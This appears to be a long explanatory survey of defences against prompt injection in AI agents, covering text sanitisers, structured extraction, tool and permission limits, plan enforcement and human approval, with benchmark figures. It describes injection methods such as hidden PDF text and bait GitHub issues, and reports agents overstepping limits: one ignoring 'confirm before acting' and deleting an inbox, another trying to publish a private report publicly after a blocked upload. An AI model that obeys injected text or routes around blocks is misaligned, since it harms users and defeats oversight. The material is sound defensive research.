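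The sanitiser also has to examine the same text that the model will receive. Murray notes that a common extraction program ignores PDF text in a switched-off layer or beyond the page's outer boundary, but that ChatGPT could still read it. A sanitiser that relied on that program's output would miss hidden text that the model could read.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained a detector on both a PDF's text and its drawing instructions. They tested it on 2,919 computer-generated files, 973 of which contained hidden instructions. The detector found 971 of these injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. The published scores imply that almost all of those false alarms were on decoys, harmless files that the researchers had matched to the injected ones. Meta's PromptGuard detector, which received only the extracted text, found about a quarter of the injected files.

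These figures come from one-page files that a single program generated, with no attacker adapting to the detector. The detector also performed poorly on some hiding methods that the researchers had left out of its training. One was the acrostic, in which particular letters of a harmless text spell out a message. When the detector compared an acrostic file with its harmless twin, it ranked the acrostic file higher only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

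### Reading a picture of the page

An agent can read a picture of the page instead of the underlying file, using either OCR or a model that accepts images. Comments, metadata, ARIA attributes and invisible characters don't appear in the picture, so the agent never receives them.

Software can still detect text in an image that people don't see. Murray found that OCR could read text so close to white that a person would see only a blank page. He reduced the problem by blurring low-contrast areas before running OCR. Attackers can also put an instruction inside a photograph or banner. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of phishing detectors built on language models, warns that a person may not notice such text during ordinary browsing, but a model that accepts images can read it. A sanitiser that examines only the page's code would also miss it.

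Speed is another obstacle. Murray's tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, even though it drew only the suspicious passages. A journal could wait that long to check each submission, but this is too slow for an agent that opens dozens of pages in one task.

### What else the filter removes

Much hidden text is useful, and a filter that checks only visibility removes it too. An agent might need the answer inside a collapsed panel, or the alt text that explains a chart. The measured effects can still be small. In Guo and Wei's tests, HTML sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second. Together with Unicode normalisation, it reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

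Removing hidden text does more harm on GitHub, where most of the hidden text aimed at agents comes from projects coordinating their own agents. Deleting all hidden comments would remove the markers used for that coordination, along with projects' notices to outside agents and the settings for their AI reviewers. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author instead of format, so that a project removes hidden text from outsiders and keeps what its own members and bots write.

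Filtering by author has its own gaps. At least 29 of the 43 attacks came from outsiders, but 13 came from the repository owner's own account. Eleven of those were bait issues in which one owner told any visiting agent to star all of the owner's projects before starting work. A visiting agent that trusted the project's members would keep those instructions. The filter can also remove too much. Hidden notes in a project's own template appear under an outsider's name in each contributor's submission, so the filter would have to compare the text with the template to recognise them.

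No version of the filter removes visible instructions, such as Saxton's note to AI assistants. Guo and Wei found that 49% of the attacks that still succeeded despite their defences were plain commands in the body of the page.

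## Reading fewer sources and passing on less of each

A defender can keep a visible instruction from the agent only by withholding text that a person can read, either by leaving out the source or by passing on just part of it. Withholding more text gives an attacker fewer opportunities but makes the agent more likely to miss something it needs.

### Choosing sources by who could have written them

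The strictest reading limit excludes a source because of who could have written or altered it. Meta's assistant that processes mail only from trusted senders does this, as does a GitHub project that removes hidden comments by outsiders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop's chatbot that looks up answers in the company's own documents but not in customer reviews. An employee could still plant an instruction in those documents, but the company could probably find out who did it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a coding agent that may consult only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. This restriction makes the agent safer but much less useful.

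An agent limited to approved sites can still read text from people no one has approved. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that shops on a site such as Amazon. The store runs the page, but a seller may have written the description and any customer may have added a review. A rule that allows the store's address lets in all of this text. A company's public GitHub project has the same problem, since anyone can file a bug report there.

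A rule limiting which sources an agent reads may also have to limit which parts of a page or record it reads. Other people can create events in a user's calendar and write the descriptions, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a booking assistant that can read which times are free but not the text of the events.

Filtering by sender works only if the defender checks the address against a list of people the user trusts. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) presents a defence that treats an email's sender field as more trustworthy than its body, because the mail tool fills in the field. In a separate test, the attacker sent the hostile emails from their own address, so the sender field was accurate but contained an address the attacker had chosen.

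### Extracting only the fields a task needs

Many tasks need only a few facts from a stranger's document. In Jacob and colleagues' method, a quarantined model, which has no control over the agent's actions, reads the document and fills in a form. The main agent sees only the form. Each field must contain a whole number, a decimal, a true-or-false value or a choice from a list the developer wrote in advance. Most model providers offer a feature that forces output into such a format.

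Suppose a company's accounts assistant receives an invoice containing an instruction to forward the company's bank statements to an outside address. Suppose also that the attack on the quarantined model succeeds completely, so the attacker can choose every value on the form. The possible harm then depends on which fields the form has.

| Field | What the attacker can choose | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
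| Is this an invoice? | Yes or no | The assistant files junk, or misses a bill |
| Due date | Any date the software accepts | It pays too early or too late |
| Amount | Any number the software accepts | It pays the wrong sum |
| Account to pay | Any valid account number | It pays the attacker |
| Notes, as free text | Any sentence | It forwards the bank statements |

A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker the least influence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one for an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can make the model answer yes, but the attacker could have got the same answer by writing an ordinary invoice. This protection works only if the agent then attaches the files without reading them.

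A date gives the attacker more choices, about 365 if the software accepts only dates in the coming year. An amount gives more still, though ordinary code can reject any sum above the original order. The attacker can make either value false but can't use it to tell the assistant to do something new. Jacob and colleagues' method prevents injected instructions, and they explicitly exclude misleading data from its scope. They also limit the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a sentence.

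The account number is more dangerous, because it decides where the money goes. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to send a payment to "Doctor John" and the text the agent looks up gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The agent uses the right tool but sends the payment to the attacker, and a format check can't catch this because the address is correctly formed.

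The notes field undoes this protection, because the quarantined model can copy the attacker's instruction into it word for word, and the main agent then reads the same sentence it would have read in the invoice. A length limit makes this harder but not impossible. For a coding agent that sees third-party code only as a formal description, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting function names to 30 characters, and they think an injection is unlikely to survive strict formatting. OpenAI tells developers that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but don't fully remove it.

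Some tasks that seem to need free text can do without it. Jacob and colleagues built three examples:

- **Shopping.** The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews, so one hostile review among many has little effect. It still reads the rest of the product page as ordinary text, so a dishonest seller could attack it through the description.
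- **Scheduling.** The other person's emails become a list of time slots. Software copies the meeting's description into the calendar without showing it to the main agent, though another agent might read it there later.
- **Fixing bugs.** The bug report becomes a category, an estimate of how large the repair is, and a list of files and line numbers. A planning model that never sees the report writes three repair plans, and a judge that does see it returns only the number of the best plan.

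Attack success fell to zero in all three. The shopping task was hard even without an attacker or a defence. The ordinary agent, using GPT-4o, fully met only 21.8% of 500 requests.

A developer has to design these forms separately for each application, a step Yu and colleagues tried to automate. Before each tool call in their system, a model specifies the expected data, its format and its limits. After the call, the model extracts only that data from the result. An agent that needs someone's email address would receive the address without the comments stored in the same contact record. However, because a model applies the format instead of fixed code, the attacker's text might influence what it passes on.

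Extraction removes little when the user wants a whole email summarised. Yu and colleagues added a trigger check for such cases, in which they show the text to a model and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the model deletes the passage that prompted the call. They tested both steps on AgentDojo with three open-weight models and three attacks with fixed wording.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 32B |
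|---|---|---|---|
| Utility without attack, no defence | 62% | 49% | 84% |
| Utility without attack, extraction | 55% | 38% | 64% |
| Utility without attack, extraction then trigger check | 48% | 29% | 45% |
| Attack success, no defence | 10.6% | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Attack success, extraction | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, extraction then trigger check | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The attack figures here are averages over the three attacks. The published averages are a quarter lower because they include the run without an attack as a zero.

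The two steps together stopped nearly all the attacks, but Qwen3 completed little more than half as many tasks as before. The trigger check alone cut Qwen3's utility to 42%, because the model often mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted it. Showing the extracting model the whole conversation raised Qwen3's utility from 64% to 72% but cut Llama's from 38% to 26%. Automatic extraction therefore depends heavily on how well the model judges what the task will need.

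### Removing text once it has served its purpose

The program can delete text from the context once the agent has taken what it needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the context-minimisation pattern and give the example of a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers. The program then deletes the message, so the instruction is no longer in the context when the model writes its answer from the query's results.

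Even after a program deletes a message from the model's context, anything the model wrote while the message was there can still be influenced by it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, sends the summary to a database or a doctor, and explains the diagnosis to the patient. If the program deletes only the patient's message, an instruction in it may survive in the summary. If the program deletes the summary too, the explanation can't refer to anything the patient said. A compromise is to record the symptoms in fixed fields with no free text.

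An injected instruction can also persist in the agent's own reasoning. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalArmor* that an agent usually writes a justification before it requests a malicious action. If that reasoning stays in the context, the agent may request the action again even after the hostile text is gone. Their system therefore replaces all the reasoning that followed the hostile text with a placeholder, so the agent has to plan again from the user's request.

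### Cleaning text with a second model

When an agent needs most of a document, a second model can remove only the suspect sentences. *PISanitizer* (2025) explains that this model has to determine what each sentence is meant to do.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model that takes the user's task and the untrusted text and writes a cleaned copy for the agent. It learned from examples of clean and injected text, each paired with the correct output. Because DataFilter sees the task, it can keep relevant commands and remove the others. Deleting every command would be simpler, but it would ruin an email that lists the week's jobs. Across several benchmarks, DataFilter reduced average attack success from over 40% to about 2%, with a loss of about 1% in utility.

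Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) present another sanitiser, SONAR, in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*. It links the user's request with the document's sentences using a language model's estimates of whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, then removes sentences that depart from the task, along with related neighbours. The researchers report attack success close to zero.

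Much simpler filters can also do well on a fixed set of attacks. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), a keyword and text-pattern filter reduced the rate at which models followed planted instructions from 87.7% to 12.6% without deleting any clean text. It would probably do worse on ordinary web text, given that Nakibly and Babo's search for known phrases on GitHub produced mostly false alarms. An attacker could also avoid the keywords.

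A sanitising model can be harder to evade than a keyword list, but it is a language model reading the attacker's text, so an attacker can deceive it into leaving an injection in place. If the sanitiser has no tools, deceiving it does no direct harm, but its output goes to an agent that does have tools.

Rewriting all of the text is no more reliable. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on command-line agents. Before an agent read a file or a command's output, its own model paraphrased any substantial prose as neutral, factual information and left code, file paths and numbers unchanged. On tasks chosen because attacks often succeeded there, this lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to about 42%, but raised it by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. A paraphrase can turn an order into a polite statement that something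 needs doing, and leaving code unchanged may preserve a malicious command. The tests with and without rewriting covered partly different tasks, so small differences may not mean much.

Lim and colleagues' sanitiser uses fixed rules rather than a model, so an attacker can't persuade it. Among other things, it removes fake role markers, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that someone's payment details have changed. But one of its rules matches the template of AgentDojo's standard attack, so good results against that attack are weak evidence of how it would handle new wording.

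### Filters against an attacker who adapts

Most of these tests used static attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks. They used programs that proposed attacks, scored the results and tried again, and they ran a competition with more than 500 people. The originally reported attack success rate was close to zero for most of the defences, but in the new tests it was above 90% for most of them.

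Four of the 12 defenses were filters that block text they classify as unsafe. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful attacks resembled ordinary workplace procedures and didn't openly try to override the user. A filter strict enough to block them would also block much more harmless text. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem.

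The automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which most real attackers can't. But the human participants still got hundreds of attacks past the filters. Nasr and colleagues didn't test sanitisers that edit text, such as DataFilter or SONAR, so the exact rates may not apply to them. Wang and colleagues didn't try optimised attacks on DataFilter, and they accept that it may fail against the most sophisticated attacks.

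Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. This helps when most malicious injections are crude, as Google found on the web. But a determined attacker can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through a filter. A yes-or-no field blocks the instruction however it is worded, because the field can't hold a sentence.

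### Labelling text instead of removing it

Some defences leave untrusted text in the context and mark it. Spotlighting, for example, uses special delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text. The model still receives every word, so this doesn't limit what it reads. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and a similar defence. AgentDojo's prepared attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

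Labelling can work better than rewriting against prepared attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues marked each piece of text with its source and added a reminder not to follow instructions inside it, attack success fell by 32.5 points, about twice as much as with rewriting. Telling the agent to obey only the user's original task, and repeating this after every piece of text, reduced attack success by 43.9 points. Neither method removes information, but both can affect the agent's work. Source labels lowered Gemma 3 12B's utility by 18.3 points.

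Where a developer puts untrusted text also signals how much weight the model should give it. OpenAI advises against putting it in developer messages, which take priority over user messages. Moving the text to a user message reduces its influence, but the model still reads it.

### When the task needs the missing text

Defenders often find it hard to predict what useful information removal will discard, because they have to decide what matters before anyone has read the text. A form for product reviews might have fields for price and ease of use but not for noise, which could be the shopper's main concern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking a model to propose suitable categories first. The coding agent that sees only formal descriptions of other people's code would miss text such as explanations and examples.

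Leaving out text can also mislead the user, even when the rest is accurate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by quoting passages from the official leaflet. The chatbot can't invent a sentence, but a manipulated search could leave out a warning about who shouldn't take the drug.

Kim and colleagues reduce these costs by cleaning text only when the agent requests a sensitive action, such as sending a message or changing a file. Their system compares how much the user's request and each piece of untrusted text contributed to that decision. It removes one item at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

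Influence of *X* = [log P(*Y* given *C*) − log P(*Y* given *C* without *X*)] ÷ length of *Y*

Here *Y* is the agent's proposed output, *C* is the full context, *X* is the item removed, and length is measured in tokens. The system cleans a piece of text if its influence exceeds that of the user's request minus a chosen margin. With a margin of zero, it cleans only text that influenced the action more than the user's request did. With a larger margin, it cleans more text. A smaller stand-in model calculates the probabilities to save time.

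Kim and colleagues report near-zero attack success on AgentDojo, with utility close to that of an undefended agent. But the check runs after the agent has read the hostile text, so the method protects only the actions on the sensitive list. An injection that only falsifies a summary would not trigger the check. The comparison may also raise false alarms when a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, because the email should then strongly influence what the agent does.

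For some tasks, a defender can safely remove little of what the agent reads. An agent that answers a stranger's letter has to read the letter, and any sentence in it could be an injection, a request the user would want to grant, or both.

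## Limiting what the agent can do

A stranger's letter may deceive an agent that has to read it, but software outside the model can still limit what the agent does. That software blocks a forbidden action no matter how persuasive the letter is or how often the model requests it.

Security engineers call this principle least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its current job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, measures an agent's risk partly by the most serious result it could cause before another independent decision is made. For an assistant that reads customer records and drafts replies, that result depends on whether it can also send the replies. Even if sending requires approval, the assistant has already read the records, so the guide also recommends limiting its access to data.

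### Why an instruction in the prompt isn't enough

A developer can also put a restriction in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

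*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured the effect of such an instruction on agents that read logs to investigate faults in cloud software. Outsiders can often write to these logs without special access, because a program that fails on a user's input typically copies that input into the error message. Shah planted commands, many disguised as official repair steps, in 32 logs and similar records, and ran each record five times with eight models. The test software intercepted every command before it could run.

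When the prompt allowed the agent to fix problems, the rate at which it requested the planted command ranged from 0% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% with Llama 3.3 70B. Shah then added an instruction to report findings and not make repairs. The rate fell below 2% for seven of the models, but Llama still requested the command in 30% of runs.

Shah recommends giving such agents only tools that read. The study didn't test this, but an agent with no tool for running commands can't run a planted one. The restriction would also help when there is no attacker. Llama requested dangerous commands in 22 of 50 runs on harmless logs, some of which described repairs that staff had already made.

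### Removing tools and narrowing the rest

The simplest way to limit what an agent can do is to remove a tool. An email assistant with no sending tool can't forward private mail, though it also can't send the replies its user wants.

Developers can also limit the agent through its credentials, the keys and tokens that give its software access to other services. If the agent has a read-only credential for a mail service, the service will reject its attempts to send mail even if the developer has left a sending tool in place. OpenAI recommends using credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task and service, and keeping them out of the model's context.

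A developer can instead keep the tool but restrict its arguments, the values that the model fills in. For example, the assistant could be allowed to write only to colleagues, or to pay only known suppliers up to a set limit. OpenAI advises enforcing such rules as close as possible to where the action takes effect, so that the payment system itself rejects a payment over the limit.

Argument restrictions work best when the developer knows the acceptable values in advance. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to invite Dora to Slack using the email address on her website. A list prepared beforehand would not contain that address, and a rule that accepts any address on the page would also accept one that an attacker put there.

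An agent that runs commands needs broader limits, because it can use the command line to do things its other tools don't allow. Even without an email tool, it could upload a private file to a website. Blocking network access except to approved addresses prevents uploads to any other address. A sandbox goes further by running the agent's commands in an isolated environment that can access only certain files, programs and network addresses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

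OpenAI's guide combines several of these limits in an example of a coding agent fixing a bug in a private project. The project contains text with instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. Rules on packages and code changes block both actions. The agent's credential lets it propose a fix but not add it to the finished product, and network restrictions help contain anything that gets past the other rules. The agent may still waste time or propose harmful code, but it can't put that code into use by itself.

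Blocking a single route may achieve little, because agents look for another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents do this by design after a refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which nobody had attacked the agent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and a separate check stopped it. A defender who wants to keep a report private therefore has to restrict every route out, including ones the task would not normally use.

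### Banning a tool or checking for authorisation

Some dangerous tools have legitimate uses. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared a complete ban on such tools with a more selective rule, using simulated agents that help run computer networks. The agents read fault reports, alerts and chat messages, any of which might contain a planted instruction or a forged approval. Their most dangerous tool changes the configuration of network devices.

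The researchers ran 80 attacks and ten properly approved changes with each of three small open-weight models. They didn't test the second-model review on the approved changes.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Second model reviews the request | 10.0% | Not tested |
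| Ban on the configuration tool | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Check against the approval record | 0% | 30 of 30 |

The ban stopped most attacks but also kept the agent from making approved changes. The selective rule allowed a change only if a separate record showed a current approval for the same tool, device and change. A forged approval in a fault report had no effect because the software never checked the report.

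None of the attacks had a matching approval in the record, so the 0% result mostly confirms that the check worked as designed. The check would fail if an attacker could alter the record. It also depends on an organisation keeping such records, and few people keep them for their personal email.

The 5% that got past the ban were 12 runs in which the agent looked up the network's internal layout. The ban didn't cover the tool it used because that tool only reads. Read-only access can still be unsafe, since the information may be what the attacker wants.

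### Choosing the tools before reading

A personal assistant may need dozens of tools over a week but only one or two for a given request. With a tool filter, the model lists the tools the user's task requires before the agent reads any untrusted content, and the software removes the others. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading mail but loses the one for sending it, and an instruction in one of those emails can't restore it.

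In the original AgentDojo study, Debenedetti and colleagues found that a tool filter reduced attack success to 7.5%. The filter worked well largely because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required the agent to send or change something.

The filter offers no protection when the user's task and the attack need the same tools. An agent that has to pay a bill must keep the payment tool, which an attacker can also use to steal money. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that the tools required for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack in 17% of AgentDojo's test cases. This figure depends on the tasks and tools the researchers chose, so it may be higher or lower in real use.

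In a long conversation, an attacker could also inject an instruction telling the agent to wait until the user requests something that brings back the tool the attack needs. AgentDojo's single-task cases don't test this.

The filter also fails when nobody can tell which tools a task needs until the agent has started reading, as when a user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email. Few of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this. *AgentDyn* (2026) counts only six that require the agent to change its plan along the way, while *Trident* (2026) counts 20 that depend on data the agent finds. On either count, AgentDojo is an easy test for defences that choose the tools or the plan at the start. *Trident* therefore introduces a harder set of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to the untrusted content.

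### Fixing the actions in advance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the action-selector pattern with a customer service chatbot that has a short list of permitted actions, such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order or directing the customer to the password settings. The model only translates the customer's request into one of these actions. It never receives the result, so text in the result can't influence what it does next. This makes the agent immune to injections in outside data, but the agent also can't look something up and choose its next step based on what it finds.

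Plan-then-execute is less restrictive. The model writes a complete list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content, and the software then allows only those calls. The agent can read the results and use them in later steps, but it can't add a step.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a user who asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The assistant plans two calls:

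1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to john.doe@company.com, with the text still to be written.

Suppose an outsider has sent the user a meeting invitation with instructions in its description. The assistant reads these instructions in step 1, after the plan is fixed. An instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger fails because no step opens the inbox and the only email goes to John Doe. An instruction to delete tomorrow's meetings also fails, because no step deletes anything.

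The plan fixes the tool and the recipient but not the text of the email, because the assistant has to write that after reading the calendar. The planted instructions could make it leave out a meeting, say that the user is on holiday, or add a link to a fake login page. The software would still allow the email, because the tool and recipient match the plan, and John Doe would receive the attacker's message from an address he trusts.

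*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a similar attack in which an agent summarises a company report from the web and emails the summary to the chief executive. The paper recommends checking the data that passes between steps and giving the agent only the tools for its current step. For example, an agent that calculates a total and then emails it would have no access to email during the calculation.

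Planning in advance works as a defense only if the software enforces the plan. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested agents that wrote a plan but used it only as guidance. Across four models, attacks on these agents succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 91% for agents that decided each step as they went.

If the calendar tool fails, or the schedule turns out to be in an attached file, an assistant following a fixed plan has to stop or make a new one. A model that makes the new plan after reading the calendar may include a step the attacker suggested.

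### Rules that change as the agent learns more

A policy language lets a developer state precisely which tool calls an agent may make. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is "alice". Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent then receives an error message and can continue with the rest of its task.

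Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent uses a language model to draft them from the user's request and update them as the agent works. That model eventually has to read untrusted content, so an attacker can deceive it too. Progent therefore checks each update with ordinary software before applying it.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

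*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. To tell them apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here it looks for a tool call that the new rules would allow and the old rules would block.

Shi and colleagues work through an example in which the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

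| What the agent has read | Proposed change to the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | First policy |
| Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack | Also allow reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Expansion, needs approval |
| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Narrowing, automatic |
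| Recent mail, including an order to forward the inbox to a stranger | Also allow sending email, if the drafting model is fooled | Expansion, needs approval |

This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but the approver still has to tell the expansion in the second row from the one in the fourth, because both come from text in an email and only one serves the user.

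On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the drafting model, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing utility. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion, to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy without any updates reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

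Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand also stopped these attacks. Progent doesn't prevent an attacker from influencing the agent's choice between permitted actions, such as which product to buy.

A defence can also have a low attack success rate when its rules are looser than necessary, because a benchmark tries only certain attacks. *Ajar* (2026) tests for this by presenting a defence with tool calls the task doesn't need and measuring how many it allows, with more weight on the harmful ones. It also measures how many necessary calls the defence allows. Of the five defences it tested on AgentDojo, two allowed almost the same amount of unnecessary access, but their utility without an attack differed by 37 percentage points. Strict rules therefore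 don't have to reduce utility much, although badly chosen ones can.

### Asking a person to approve

When the software holds an action for approval, a person can catch problems that are hard to express as rules. If the user reads the email to John Doe before it goes out, they may notice the missing meeting or the strange link. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend approval for critical or irreversible actions, such as payments and changes to a live database.

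How much a reviewer catches depends on what the approval request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

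The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and divided them among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
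| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information helped people reject unsafe requests, but they took longer and rejected slightly more legitimate ones. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, its plausible effect ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewers can also miss content that the screen hides.

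Half the requests in that study were unsafe, which may have kept people alert. In ordinary use almost every request is harmless, and people get used to clicking "approve", which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% approval rate isn't proof of carelessness, since most of the requests were probably safe.

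Anthropic's experiment gives stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without telling them, replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing these requests with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

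Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what its code will do.

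Yan tested whether letting people set rules in advance reduces the burden of approving actions. The 113 participants had no professional software background, and the agent they used exceeded its instructions without any attacker involved. Some participants approved or rejected each of 18 actions. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The second group saw fewer requests, about 11 on average, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

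An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it is usually another language model and can make mistakes. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19% of prompt injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's automated reviewer switched on. Against three Claude models, only 0.09% succeeded without Anthropic's reviewer and none succeeded with it, so the test provides little evidence of how much that reviewer contributed. OpenAI's guide advises companies never to rely solely on a reviewing model to prevent an action that must not happen automatically. For those actions, a fixed rule has to block the request or hold it for a person to review.

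## Why limiting reading and limiting action are different defences

Reading limits and action limits interrupt an attack at different points. For an injection to do harm, three things have to happen:

1. Hostile text reaches the model's context.
2. The model follows it.
3. A harmful action is available, and nothing outside the model stops it.

Let *r* be the probability that the text reaches the model, *c* the probability that the model complies once it has the text, and *a* the probability that the harmful action goes through once the model attempts it. Then:

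Probability of harm = *r* × *c* × *a*

Reading limits lower *r*, and training the model to resist injections lowers *c*. Action limits lower *a* or reduce the damage when the action goes through. A £50 cap on payments may not stop an attacker from getting a payment, but it limits the loss to £50.

Suppose half of the hostile emails sent to an assistant reach its model, the model follows one in ten of those, and the action it then attempts goes through 40% of the time. With these invented numbers, the result is:

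0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02

Out of 1,000 hostile emails, 500 reach the model, the model follows 50 of those, and 20 of those do harm. Halving the proportion that gets through at any one step would cut the number of harmful emails to ten, and reducing it to zero would prevent all 20.

The three factors can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because *c* and *a* are each conditional on the steps before. But a defender can't assume that changing one factor will leave the others unchanged, since a single mistake can weaken two defences at once.

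The factors also help interpret test results. AgentDojo delivers the attacker's text through the same tools the agent needs for its task, so *r* is high by design. The attack success rate against an undefended agent there mostly reflects *c* and *a*, and doesn't measure how often agents encounter hostile text in everyday use.

### Cases that separate the two

Suppose a user uploads a supplier's contract to an agent with no tools, and hidden text in the file leads the model to report a notice period of two months when the contract requires two years. Removing the hidden text would have prevented this error. Restricting tools could not have, because the agent needed none to write the summary it was asked for. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for a ChatGPT setting that restricts connections to the web and other services, acknowledges that a malicious instruction hidden in an uploaded file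 could still cause an incorrect answer. One could count the false summary as a harmful action, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do with an agent's replies. The formula then still holds, but *a* is close to 1 for any agent that answers its user.

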